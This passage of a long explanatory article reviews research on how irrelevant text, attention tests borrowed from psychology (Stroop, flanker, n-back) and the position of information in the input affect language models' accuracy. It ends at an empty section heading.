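In this example, a remark about computer simulations weakens "Berlin" almost as much as a flat statement that the capital is Munich. Over many questions, the average effect varies by model. A short irrelevant fact lowered the gold logit by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.38 in the older GPT-2 XL, but raised it by 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the fall in Llama was harmless because the strongest competing answer fell too, so the right answer's lead shrank by only 0.28. Longer text reduced the lead more. A Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens cut it by between 0.73 and 1.26 in all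 five models.

The sentence about Paris helps, even though it contains a wrong answer, because it shows by example that the next word should be the name of a city. In the experiments in *Llama See, Llama Do*, a fact about another country's capital raised the wrong city's probability from about 0.01 to 0.1 percent, and the right city's from 83 to 91 percent.

An added sentence helps more when the question is ambiguous, as with the sentence about Russia's main language. Llama's most likely continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football" until the added sentence made "Spanish" more likely. On questions about languages in general, a related fact raised the right answer's probability from 23 to 56 percent. An irrelevant fact raised it just as much, while a random word lowered it slightly. Perhaps any factual sentence makes a factual continuation more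 likely.

Related context can lower accuracy. When Liu and Chu put statements such as "Paris is part of France" before questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?", Llama's accuracy fell from 79 to 45 percent. The statements may have failed as examples because they don't show how to answer a question. The version of Llama trained to follow instructions lost only 6 percentage points.

### From "Computers" to "Berlin"

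An irrelevant sentence seems to leave the model's knowledge of Germany almost unchanged. Besides attention heads, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one token's vector at a time. MLPs add associated information, so the vector for "Germany" gains information about Germany. Kukreja and colleagues measured how strongly these additions pointed to a country's own attributes rather than another country's. The measure was almost the same when an irrelevant sentence came first. The vector for "Computers" gains associations in the same way.

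Other heads copy words from the added sentence to the last position in the prompt, where the model computes its next token. To test this, Kukreja and colleagues replaced one word's value vector with another's while keeping the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output moved towards the new word. This copying does not explain the loss of support for "Berlin" either. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the irrelevant sentence, the gold logit rose by about 0.1 in Pythia and hardly changed in the other four models.

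Perhaps the heads that should find the answer attend to the wrong sentence. Certain heads in the middle layers attend strongly to an answer stated in the context. The ten that Kukreja and colleagues selected in each model gave a stated answer between 19 and 27 percent of their attention weight, and an unrelated sentence only about 1 percent.

This result is partly due to how Kukreja and colleagues selected the heads. They chose heads that gave much weight to stated answers and little to irrelevant text, so the result is weaker evidence against misdirected attention than it looks. It shows that the network contains such heads and that support for "Berlin" can fall while they still attend to the stated answer, but it does not show that most heads behave this way.

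Another group of heads, mostly in later layers, does attend to the irrelevant sentence. Kukreja and colleagues scored every head by multiplying its attention weight on that sentence by the drop in its direct contribution to the right answer. They call the top scorers intrusion heads. In Llama, 17 of the top 20 are in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. The two groups share no heads, but that alone means little because fewer than one shared head would be expected by chance.

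Each intrusion head's output is a sum, so the researchers could separate the contribution of the added sentence from that of the rest of the prompt. The added sentence's contribution pushes the model towards "Computers" and related words, but on average it has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" falls because the head adds less of it from the question itself.

Competition for attention weight can explain some of this, though it fits some models better than others. A head that attends to the irrelevant sentence has less weight left for the rest of the prompt. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of that weight came from the marker at the start of the text, which contributes almost nothing to the answer. Their loss of support arose mainly at the last token, "is", probably because earlier layers had already changed its vector. In GPT-2 XL, the loss came mostly from the words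 that name the country and ask for its capital.

### Trying to undo the damage

Kukreja and colleagues ran each problem without the distractor, took the vector at the last token position in a layer near the end of the network, and substituted it for the corresponding vector in the run with the distractor. This was the most successful repair, recovering 97.6 percent of the accuracy lost to distractors, averaged over four tasks. Two of the tasks were sets of word problems, including GSM-IC, and two were sets of questions about Wikipedia passages or medical abstracts.

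That number is less impressive than it sounds. In Llama, the researchers made the replacement at layer 30 of 32, when the model has almost finished computing its next token, so they came close to pasting in the clean answer. They use the result as a standard for judging other repairs. Nobody could use the method in practice, because it needs a copy of the problem with the distractor already removed.

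Kukreja and colleagues replaced the output of all attention heads in the middle third of the network at the last position with their output from the clean run. In four of the five models, this reversed 41 to 90 percent of the fall in the gold logit. In the fifth, Qwen, a short irrelevant sentence had helped, and the replacement did nothing against a long one. Blocking attention from the last position to the added text in these same heads raised the gold logit by at most 0.17. So most of the change must reach these heads indirectly, through vectors that the irrelevant sentence has already altered.

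The same replacement is useless as a defence, because output from a run without context lacks the effects of good context as well as bad. When the context stated the answer, the replacement removed 45 to 87 percent of the benefit of that context in those four models.

Masking the intrusion heads is more selective. Kukreja and colleagues picked about ten per model, roughly 1 percent of all heads, and left out those that also help retrieve useful information. At the last position, the mask stops the chosen heads from attending to the context, and softmax redistributes that attention among the remaining tokens. This recovered an average of 57 percent of the lost accuracy across the four tasks. For example, eight unneeded Wikipedia paragraphs cut Llama's score from 68 to 18 percent, and the mask raised it to 47. Masking twenty heads, including some with both roles, recovered only 31 percent on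 average.

This is the best evidence that a few heads cause errors by attending to irrelevant text. This explanation fits factual prompts like the capital example less well. On those prompts, irrelevant text lowered Llama's gold logit by more than 1, and masking the ten heads raised it by only about 0.01 to 0.02. The mask may help on the larger tasks for some other reason, such as weakening the influence of passages that resemble the useful ones.

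The mask also covers any useful text in the context. When a prompt contained both an irrelevant sentence and the stated answer, masking the whole context in a set of twenty intrusion heads made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. Masking only the irrelevant part requires knowing beforehand which part that is.

### Small models and short prompts

All five models in the detailed analysis are base models, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The largest has about 8 billion parameters. Kukreja and colleagues also tested a few larger models on GSM-IC. An irrelevant sentence lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 57.8 to 40.8 percent and Qwen2.5-72B's from 90 to 84 percent, so larger models lose accuracy too. But the researchers tried only the late replacement on these models and did not trace the route through them.

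It is also unclear how entrainment changes with model size. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As size increased, the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97 logits, while the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30. Liu and Chu tested newer models with whole sentences and found that the tendency to repeat a false statement rose slightly with size. Neither result can be safely assumed to hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

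The prompts are also short, while an agent's record can be hundreds of times longer. In Kukreja and colleagues' tests on factual prompts, the added text was at most 300 tokens long, and the drop in the correct answer's logit levelled off at about 50 tokens.

### Priming as a human comparison

In what psychologists call priming, one stimulus changes a person's response to a later one without the person intending it. For example, people recognise "nurse" as a word faster after "doctor" than after "bread". This happens even when they keep looking at "nurse" and remember what it means.

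Part of the harmful effect of an irrelevant sentence resembles priming. The information about Germany stays intact and some heads still attend to the relevant words, but the earlier words change how strongly the model supports its answer. The intrusion heads promote both "Computers" and words associated with it, much as "doctor" makes "nurse" easier for people to recognise. However, priming experiments usually show that a word helps a related word, so the fall in support for an unrelated answer is a looser match.

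Misdirected attention may still explain another part of the effect. The intrusion heads give weight to the irrelevant sentence, and masking these heads helps. Lee and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on trivial counting questions with distracting numbers added, and found that it gave the distractors much more attention weight when it answered wrongly. This is only a correlation, since a model already heading for a wrong answer may attend more to the distractors as a result. Their distractors also shared surface features with the question, unlike a remark about computers before a question about Germany.

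Attention weight is an imperfect measure of influence. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed small models so that punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "of" received 16 to 24 percent more weight. Two models performed no better or worse, one showed mixed effects, and one may have become slightly worse. Such words carry little content, so extra weight on "Computers" might matter more.

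Researchers have also given language models priming tests designed for people. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes one that uses words with two meanings, such as "post". After reading a sentence in which "post" meant a job, ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna, like people, more often responded to "post" with a word related to that meaning, such as "work".

People and models match less closely in how sentence structure primes them. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports that surprising sentences prime a structure more strongly in both, but people respond more to the pattern of "gave the book to Mary", while models respond more to "gave Mary the book". Priming in people also depends partly on how long ago the first stimulus appeared, whereas a pause makes no difference to a model if its context stays the same.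 *Llama See, Llama Do* explicitly makes no claim that entrainment resembles anything in human psychology.

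## Attention tests from psychology given to people and to models

Besides priming tests, researchers have given models attention tests designed for people, keeping the rule the same and the distraction that tempts people to break it much the same. Models fail some of these tests badly, including a few that people find easy. It is less clear that the tests measure the same thing in models as in people.

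### Lists of coloured words

The most widely reported comparison is a Stroop experiment that Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan published in PNAS Nexus in 2026. They showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, pictures of word lists and asked them either to read the words or to name the colours. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes five kinds of list: colour words in matching ink, colour words in conflicting ink, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and strings of the letter X. The lists had 1 to 40 items.

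In a Stroop test with five conflicting words, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly. Its accuracy fell to 57 percent with 10 words, 22 percent with 20 and 15 percent with 40, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 percent with 20 words but 24 percent with 40. Word reading stayed near perfect, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*.

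TechRadar puts human accuracy at about 95 percent, even in sessions of up to an hour. As in Stroop's original experiment, a conflict between a word and its color mostly slows people down, whereas it made the models less accurate.

Mixed lists were harder still. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, the journal's press release, puts the models' accuracy on the conflicting words in these lists near zero. (Dolan's figures of 1 percent for GPT-4o and 10 percent for Claude at 40 words probably belong here, although Dolan attributes them to lists in which every word conflicted.)

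People also find a conflicting item easier when the one before it conflicted too. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes this as a signature of human cognitive control. The models showed a similar pattern, doing better when every word conflicted than when only some did. The cause may be different, though, because a matching word gets the same answer whether the model names the colour or reads the word. After a run of matching words, its earlier answers therefore fit both rules.

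In September 2025, Patel's team ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvements. In its Thinking mode, GPT-5 could do the task without errors by writing and running a program.

### Could the models see the colours?

Models might fail a picture test because they read pictures badly. The strings of X control for this. Each had as many letters as the colour word it replaced, and heise's *Stroop effect* reports that this was the only condition in which the models were completely correct. A model that lost its place in a long list, or couldn't tell small patches of colour apart, should have failed here too. Scores near zero also fit badly with poor picture reading, because even a guess at the colour would sometimes be right, so the models were reading the words instead of naming the colours.

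GPT-4o's percentages convert to roughly 4.5 correct colours out of 5, 6 out of 10, 4.5 out of 20 and 6 out of 40, so the count barely changes with the length of the list. This would happen if the model named the first few colours and then switched to reading the words, which gives a wrong answer for every conflicting word. The averages don't prove this, because a few perfect lists among many failed ones could produce the same totals. Accuracy at each position in the list would show which explanation is right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the pattern less well, with about 15 correct out of 20 but only 10 out of 40.

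The X strings don't rule out every problem with the image, because a model's image encoder, the network that turns a picture into vectors, may represent a colour less strongly when a real word is present. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested two encoders by checking which of ten captions best matched a picture of a single colour word printed in a conflicting ink colour. CLIP matched the right word 97.8 percent of the time but the right ink about 20 percent. SigLIP-2 scored 100 percent on words and 5 to 6 percent on ink. When the researchers scrambled the letters into a nonsense word, about 78 percent of CLIP's answers matched the ink.

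Part of the bias towards the word can arise during encoding, before a language model produces any text. Encoding can't fully explain GPT-4o's behavior, because the model overcame that bias in 91 percent of cases when the list was short.

Wording also matters a great deal. Teker and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL, a small open model, for the ink colour of single words. When the prompt told it to ignore the written word, it was right 31.1 percent of the time. A shorter question that didn't mention ignoring anything raised this to 60 percent. Across other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 percent. Perhaps mentioning the word made the model more likely to answer with it, though the two prompts differed in other ways too. On GSM-IC, by contrast, telling models they could ignore irrelevant information helped a little.

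The press release also describes a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, with no instructions. It recognised the Stroop test and listed each word with a colour, but only seven of the ten colours were right. The errors resemble goal neglect, but nobody had given Claude a rule to follow, and this is only one conversation.

### Thirteen tests in text

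Converting the tests into text avoids the problem of reading images. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) converted 13 tests, gave them to 54 open-weight models, and compared the answers with published data on people who had taken the original tests. In their version of the Stroop task, a written label states the colour of a word, and the model has to report that colour and ignore the word itself.

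The models were right 92.6 percent of the time when the word and label matched and 55.5 percent when they conflicted. People's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 92.5 percent. On conflicting items, the models answered with the word itself 37.6 percent of the time and people 4.2 percent. These answers make up about 85 percent of the models' errors and a little over half of people's.

Three of the other tests also concern control or memory. In the flanker task, a person reports the direction of the middle arrow in a row and ignores its neighbours. In the go/no-go task, the person presses a key for one colour and does not press it for another. In the 2-back task, the person watches a sequence of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. The last column of the table covers the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters.

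| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors with conflict (points) | 5.1 | 37.1 | 9.4 |
| Flanker: extra errors with conflict (points) | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Go/no-go: presses for the wrong colour (%) | 21.4 | 25.4 | 0 |
| 2-back: ordinary letters wrongly called a match (%) | 7.1 | 32.8 | 42.2 |

On the Stroop task, the nine largest models come close to people. They exceed the human figure by about 4 points, with an uncertainty range from 3 points below it to 14 above. But Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend with size across the whole set of models, so the results from these nine are weak evidence that scale removes the problem.

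The flanker average includes many models that did poorly even when all the arrows pointed the same way, so conflicting arrows could lower their accuracy only a little. Among the 18 models that did better than chance when the arrows agreed, conflicting arrows lowered accuracy by 32 points more than they did in people.

The large models did better than people on the go/no-go task, making no false responses. People make these errors because they have to respond quickly and soon get used to pressing the key. The text version has no deadline and no key, which mostly removes these causes of error.

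The 2-back result best illustrates the main lesson of *CogBattery*, that people and models can show the same effect but make different errors. Some letters in the sequence are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance, such as one or three places back. Both people and models wrongly accept lures more often than ordinary letters. This similarity alone doesn't show that models have a human-like working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind and use them. People said "match" 37 points more often for true matches than for lures, but models did so only 5 points more often. The models also accepted about a third of the ordinary letters, and similar results from a person would suggest that they were hardly doing the task.

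This excess of false alarms was no smaller in the largest models, though its size is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 9.5 to 64 points. It also does not come only from models that give the same answer almost every time. When Hou and colleagues left out the 16 models that did this, the excess across the rest was still 24 points.

### Good memory and the letter in the middle

A model can have all the information it was given and still use it badly. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models several memory tests and two tests of control, each in 30 wordings. The models repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. Reversing digits was harder, and the models' accuracy with 15 digits ranged from zero to 83 percent. People can usually reverse only about five.

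One flanker task used letters. A middle letter of X or C called for one response, and B or V for the other, so the C in BBCBB conflicts with its neighbours. When the letters conflicted, the models were right only 40 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 96 percent for people.

That range is suspicious. With two possible responses, guessing gives 50 percent, whereas a model that always followed the flankers would get every conflicting string wrong. The models may often have failed to find the middle letter. High accuracy on strings without conflict doesn't rule this out, because any letter in such a string leads to the right response. An earlier version of the work, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), acknowledges that the models might have trouble with the concept of a centre. Asking for the middle letter with no response rule would be a simple way to check.

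When the models reasoned in writing, accuracy with conflict rose from 47.1 to 91 percent for a small Llama model and from 63.8 to 98.5 percent for a larger Qwen model. They used hundreds of tokens or more for a decision that takes a person less than half a second. The reasoning was equally long with and without conflict, so even its length, a rough substitute for reaction time, doesn't reproduce the slowing seen in people. Some of the reasoning was about where the middle was, which again suggests that the models have trouble finding it.

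Reasoning helped much less on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. In this test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out the current rule from being told "right" or "wrong" and notice when it changes without warning. Healthy adults sort about 77 percent of the cards correctly. The models without reasoning scored 12 to 52 percent, and the best result with reasoning was 53 percent. Some of the reasoning exceeded a 30,000-token limit without reaching an answer.

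Psychologists look for perseveration on this test, which means sticking to the old rule after it has changed. The 2025 version reports perseveration in 31 to 50 percent of the models' responses. The 2026 version reports 10 percent or less for the same six models, and far more errors of other kinds. Keeping an old rule is a different problem from never finding one, so the test gives much stronger evidence that the models perform poorly than it gives for any explanation of why.

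### Misunderstanding a task and losing it

A model can fail a psychological test because it never understood the rule, stopped following it, or followed it but made mistakes. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened. One team concluded from n-back results that GPT-3.5 had a working memory limit of about three items, similar to the human limit. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) later presented a way to distinguish the three causes of failure.

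Hu and Lewis gave the models instructions and a complete worked sequence of 24 letters, then had them answer for 24 new letters, one at a time. The models had to write down both letters they were comparing, which shows when a model given a 2-back task is doing 1-back instead, comparing a letter with the one just before it.

The models fell into three groups on the 2-back task, in which they had to retrieve the letter from two steps earlier. Qwen 1.5 14B was right only 9 percent of the time. It did 1-back throughout, giving the letter from one step earlier, and ten short practice rounds with corrections didn't get it to give two correct answers in a row. Llama 3.1 70B was right 99 percent of the time. Gemma 2 27B scored 57 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 51 percent. Gemma started with 2-back, but about halfway through the 24 letters, 1-back answers became more common than correct ones.

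To find out why, the researchers wrote some of Gemma's earlier answers for it. The more 1-back answers they added to the record, the more strongly the model favoured 1-back afterwards, despite the instructions and the worked sequence. This is pattern continuation, in which a model takes a step largely because it fits the preceding record, not because it suits the task. Correct answers in the record had a weaker effect.

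Only Gemma's pattern resembles that of a person who loses track of a task, and its earlier errors led to more errors, which can happen without tiredness or wandering thoughts. Qwen's pattern looks like a misunderstanding of the task. If a person made the same error from the first letter to the last, an experimenter would explain the task again and exclude the result from any estimate of memory.

However, misunderstanding the task and losing track of its rules don't explain all n-back errors. Llama 3.1 70B's retrieval accuracy fell gradually to 57 percent at 10-back, where its probabilities still favoured the correct distance or one close to it. Showing the model worked sequences of increasing difficulty raised its 10-back score to 72 percent.

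Dongyu Gong, who led the study of GPT-3.5, has since looked inside 15 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, always showed the correct answers to earlier letters, so mistakes couldn't build up. Gong measured performance by *d*′, which compares the rate of correct "match" answers, *H*, with the rate of false ones, *F*:

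*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A hit rate of 84 percent and a false alarm rate of 16 percent give a *d*′ of about 2, and equal hit and false alarm rates give zero. The median *d*′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. In most cases, the answers still fitted the instructed number of steps back better than any other number.

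When the models missed a true match in 2-back, the attention heads that mattered most for the task had usually attended to the right letter. They gave more weight to a neighbouring line in only 16 percent of the misses. On lures, where the matching letter was in the wrong place, the heads mostly attended to the lure itself. But in 95 percent of the cases where the model accepted a lure, a simple classifier could detect the wrong position from the model's internal vectors, so the model had computed this information but made little use of it.

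Gong then concentrated the attention weights of the models' top three heads, which raised *d*′ by a median of only 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of every letter except the correct one raised it by 0.60. The second change requires knowing the correct position in advance, so it can help identify the cause of the errors but can't be used to fix them. It suggests that the errors come mainly from interference by other letters when the model makes its decision, rather than from attending to the wrong position.

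Gong's models wrongly labeled a median of 4 percent of ordinary letters as matches in 2-back, compared with 33 percent in *CogBattery*. The two studies used different models and procedures. Gong supplied three solved sequences and used separate practice data to set the threshold between "match" and "no match". Hou and colleagues took each model's direct answer and left its earlier answers, right or wrong, in the context. Some of the errors in *CogBattery* may therefore reflect a bias toward answering "match" or the influence of many earlier mistakes in the context.

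The same model can score quite differently from one study to the next. Llama 3.1 70B scored 99 percent on Hu and Lewis's 2-back task but 82 percent in a study by de Langis and colleagues, who varied the prompt and didn't report having the model write out the letter it had retrieved.

### Missing control or a different test

Patel, Wang and Fan conclude that transformers, the kind of network behind these models, lack the executive control that people use to keep to a goal when another response competes with it. They argue that an instruction to name colours is a soft constraint that the habit of reading eventually overcomes. Substantial evidence supports this view. The models could identify the colours and handle short lists, and their errors followed the stronger habit of reading, as human errors do.

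Their abstract goes further and calls transformers "fundamentally limited" in resolving such conflicts over long contexts. Patel was more cautious in an interview with Dolan, saying "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task" and suggesting that more training data could let models handle longer lists. Patel would regard this as a task-specific skill rather than general control.

The opposing argument concerns construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A Stroop score is evidence of a person's control because decades of research on people connect the two. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI, points out that a model does not belong to the population for which psychologists calibrated those tests, so its score may not have the usual meaning. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) uses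 the term "measurement phantoms" for the resulting errors, in which researchers mistake regularities in language for psychological traits.

One test in *CogBattery* was meant to measure confidence but seems to have mostly measured a preference for a label. It asks for a high or low wager on each answer, and 37 of the 54 models always made the same wager, which could be mistaken for having no sense of when they are right. When the researchers relabelled the wagers A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models kept choosing the same letter nearly every time.

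The text versions also leave out much of what makes the tests hard for people. A person, usually after some practice, sees each letter briefly and has to answer before a deadline, whereas a model has the earlier letters in its context and no time limit. The text Stroop task also removes the contrast between reading a word and naming a colour, because the model reads both the word and the colour label. Good scores on that version therefore don't contradict the failures with coloured lists.

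If the tests measured the same abilities in models as in people, scores on related tests should rise and fall together in both. Digit span and n-back, both memory tests, had a correlation of 0.32 in one group of 345 people but only 0.08 across the 54 models. Hou and colleagues also checked whether the usual groupings of tests, such as memory or control, helped predict the scores of unfamiliar model families. About 15 percent of random groupings did at least as well. These results are only suggestive, because the difference between people and models in how the tests cluster was uncertain.

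How to settle the disagreement over written reasoning and code depends on what one wants to know. Patel compares them to blurring one's vision to avoid reading the words, which would spoil the test. De Langis and colleagues left reasoning models out of the 2025 version of their work for a similar reason, since the human tests are fast enough to prevent deliberation. But for someone who needs an agent to follow an instruction, written reasoning or code that works reliably is as good as direct control.

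The failures are real, since the models could often follow the instruction but didn't. The evidence that the architecture is missing a part is much weaker. Scores went from 24 to 97 percent depending on the wording, and from 47 to 91 percent with written reasoning, which is hard to explain if a part is absent. These results fit better with the view that training has produced control that works in some conditions but not in others.

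Two gaps in the evidence limit what we can conclude. Hou and colleagues tested no people on their text versions, so the change of format may explain part of each difference between people and models. Apart from Patel's small test of September 2025, the comparisons also cover mainly open models and older closed ones, and none includes a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has released since then.

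## Where in the input the information sits

Most of the attention tests fit into a short prompt, with the rule and the items close together. An agent's record can run to many thousands of tokens, and the one line the agent needs may be anywhere in it. A position effect is a change in performance caused only by moving that line. A perfect reader would show no position effect, because moving the line doesn't change what the text says.

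### One useful passage among twenty

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph could answer. They gave a model each question along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search system ranked most relevant among those without the answer. Liu and colleagues then varied the position of the passage with the answer.

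Accuracy was usually highest when the useful passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped. Moving the useful passage could lower the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo by more than 20 percent. The model answered 88.3 percent of the questions correctly when it received only the useful passage, and 56.1 percent when it received no passages. When it received 20 or 30 passages with the useful one in the worst position, its accuracy fell below 56.1 percent.

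That last comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the prompt told it to use only the supplied search results. If it followed that instruction and missed the useful passage, it could not fall back on what it had learned in training. The U-shape doesn't depend on this comparison, because the prompt was the same for every position.

A second test used no natural language. The model received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect at every length, but a long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent when the requested pair was in the worst position. When the researchers put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it, the same model scored 100 percent. A model processes text from left to right, so if the request comes only at the end, the model processes every pair before it reaches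 the identifier it has to match.

The same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages. Judging which of 20 related passages answers a question is harder than finding an exact match, and knowing the question in advance may not be enough.

Liu and colleagues also found the U in a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so instruction training can't be its only source. Models with enlarged context windows did no better than the ordinary versions on inputs that fitted into both. In the Llama 2 family, the smallest model favoured only the end of the input, while the two larger ones favoured both ends.

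### The human curve

Psychologists had known a similar curve for decades. The standard example is Bennet Murdock's 1962 experiment, described in Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*. Murdock presented 103 psychology students with lists of words, one word at a time, and asked them to recall as many as they could in any order. They remembered the first three or four words better than those in the middle, where the curve was flat, and recall rose steeply towards the end of the list. Psychologists call the advantage of the first items primacy and that of the last items recency.

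Primacy in people seems to depend on rehearsal. *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, a report from Stanford University, describes an experiment in which people rehearsed aloud while they studied a list. They repeated the early words most, and the more they repeated a word, the more likely they were to recall it. They were also very likely to recall the words they had repeated just before the test, which would explain recency.

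In 1966, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz separated the recall advantage for the first words in a list (primacy) from the advantage for the last words (recency). When people had to count for 30 seconds before recalling the list, recency disappeared and primacy remained. The textbook explanation is that rehearsal has moved the first words into long-term memory, while the last words are still in a short-term store, which the counting overwrites.

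*A&S model does not fit Murdock data* argues that the best-known version of this explanation, by Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin, makes predictions that don't seem to match Murdock's results. Other researchers put a distracting activity after every word and found that recency could survive, even though the distraction should have emptied the short-term store.

Poltrock and MacLeod (1977), in *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*, used this method with 15 seconds of distraction before and after each of ten words. Immediately after a list, people showed primacy when they recalled the words freely but not when they only recognised them. Looking up an answer in context is closer to recognition than to free recall, so Murdock's curve may be the wrong human result to compare with a model's performance.

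### Why the two ends have an advantage

A language model doesn't rehearse, so its primacy effect needs another explanation. One candidate is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As a result, the earlier a token comes, the more tokens can attend to it.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose there are four tokens and two layers, and every token spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can read. After the first layer:

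- position 1 contains only token 1;
- position 2 contains half of token 1 and half of token 2;
- position 3 contains a third of each of the first three tokens;
- position 4 contains a quarter of each token.

In the second layer, position 4 averages these four mixtures. Token 1 is in all of them, token 2 in three, token 3 in two and token 4 in one, so their shares are:

Token 1: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 ≈ 0.52

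Token 2: (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 ≈ 0.27

Token 3: (1/3 + 1/4) / 4 ≈ 0.15

Token 4: (1/4) / 4 ≈ 0.06

With a single layer, each token would have a share of 0.25. The first token's advantage comes from repeating the averaging, and it grows with every layer.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, gives the general formula for long inputs. Let *x* be a token's position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and *H* the number of layers. The token's influence on the last position is then proportional to

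(ln(1/*x*))^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

With two layers, a token one tenth of the way through the input has about 3.3 times the influence of a token halfway through, and with six layers, about 400 times.

On this calculation the latest token would matter least, which is the opposite of what happens. The missing part is the residual connection. Each layer adds its output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so a token keeps some of its own information however much it gathers from others. Suppose each position keeps half of its old vector and takes the other half from the attention average:

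| Share of the last position after two layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Half attention, half residual | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Most of token 4's new share (0.25 of 0.39) comes from the route where it keeps its own vector through both layers. The first and last tokens now have the largest shares, although the calculation doesn't depend on what the tokens mean or what the model has learned.

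### Before training and after it

Chowdhury tested this on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, measuring how much the vector at the last of 2,048 positions changes when the input at each earlier position changes slightly. The influence of each position closely followed the predicted U shape. Removing the model's position encoding made almost no difference, although engineers often blame it for the weak influence of middle positions.

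The fully trained version of the same model still showed the U, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. Training had added sharp peaks of influence in the middle, where one document ended and another began, but the middle as a whole remained weak.

Chowdhury acknowledges that influence is different from accuracy. A model may copy a token correctly even if the token has little influence, and Claude 1.3 found its identifiers almost perfectly wherever they were in the input. Trained heads also don't spread their attention evenly, and Huan and Yuan (2026) don't assume that they do in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. They find that the mask can strengthen early tokens and that residual connections can preserve an advantage for late ones, but that neither by itself forces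 a U-shaped pattern. The smallest Llama 2 model supports this finding, since it had both features but favoured only the end of the input.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper whose title also begins *Lost in the Middle*, looked for the cause in training. They trained three small models from scratch, two versions of GPT-2 and a Llama with 1 billion parameters, on two tasks borrowed from research on human memory, using lists of 64 items. In free recall, the model has to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally. In the running span task, it has to repeat only the last one to seven items, so the end of the list matters most.

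Models trained on free recall remembered almost everything. They showed primacy only in the order of their answers, which usually began with the first word and moved forward through the list. Models trained on running span did best on the most recent items. Training on both tasks together gave the two GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama still recalled nearly everything but now began its answers from either end of the list.

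Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the U-shaped curve is an adaptation and not simply a loss of information. On this view, ordinary training text sometimes requires a model to use information from anywhere in a document and sometimes mainly recent information, and the model learns to do both. The experiment shows that such a mixture can produce the curve, but it doesn't measure how much of each demand real training text contains.

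Training demands can't explain the primacy by themselves, because free recall doesn't reward a model for preferring the first word. On the same task, T5 showed no primacy and was about equally likely to start its answer from any place in the list. T5 has no causal mask on its input, so every input token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. A recurrent network, an older design that processes tokens one after another, showed strong primacy. Processing the input in one direction therefore seems to matter more than the mask.

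Models that read in both directions can still be affected by where the information sits. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, a relative of T5, and its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position when the input was no longer than those it had trained on. On longer inputs, its accuracy also followed a U-shaped curve.

Chowdhury and Salvatore et al. both trace primacy to the one-way design of the network. Chowdhury attributes recency to residual connections, while Salvatore et al. attribute it to the demands of training. Both causes could be at work, since training could strengthen a bias that the network has from the start.

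### Attention sinks

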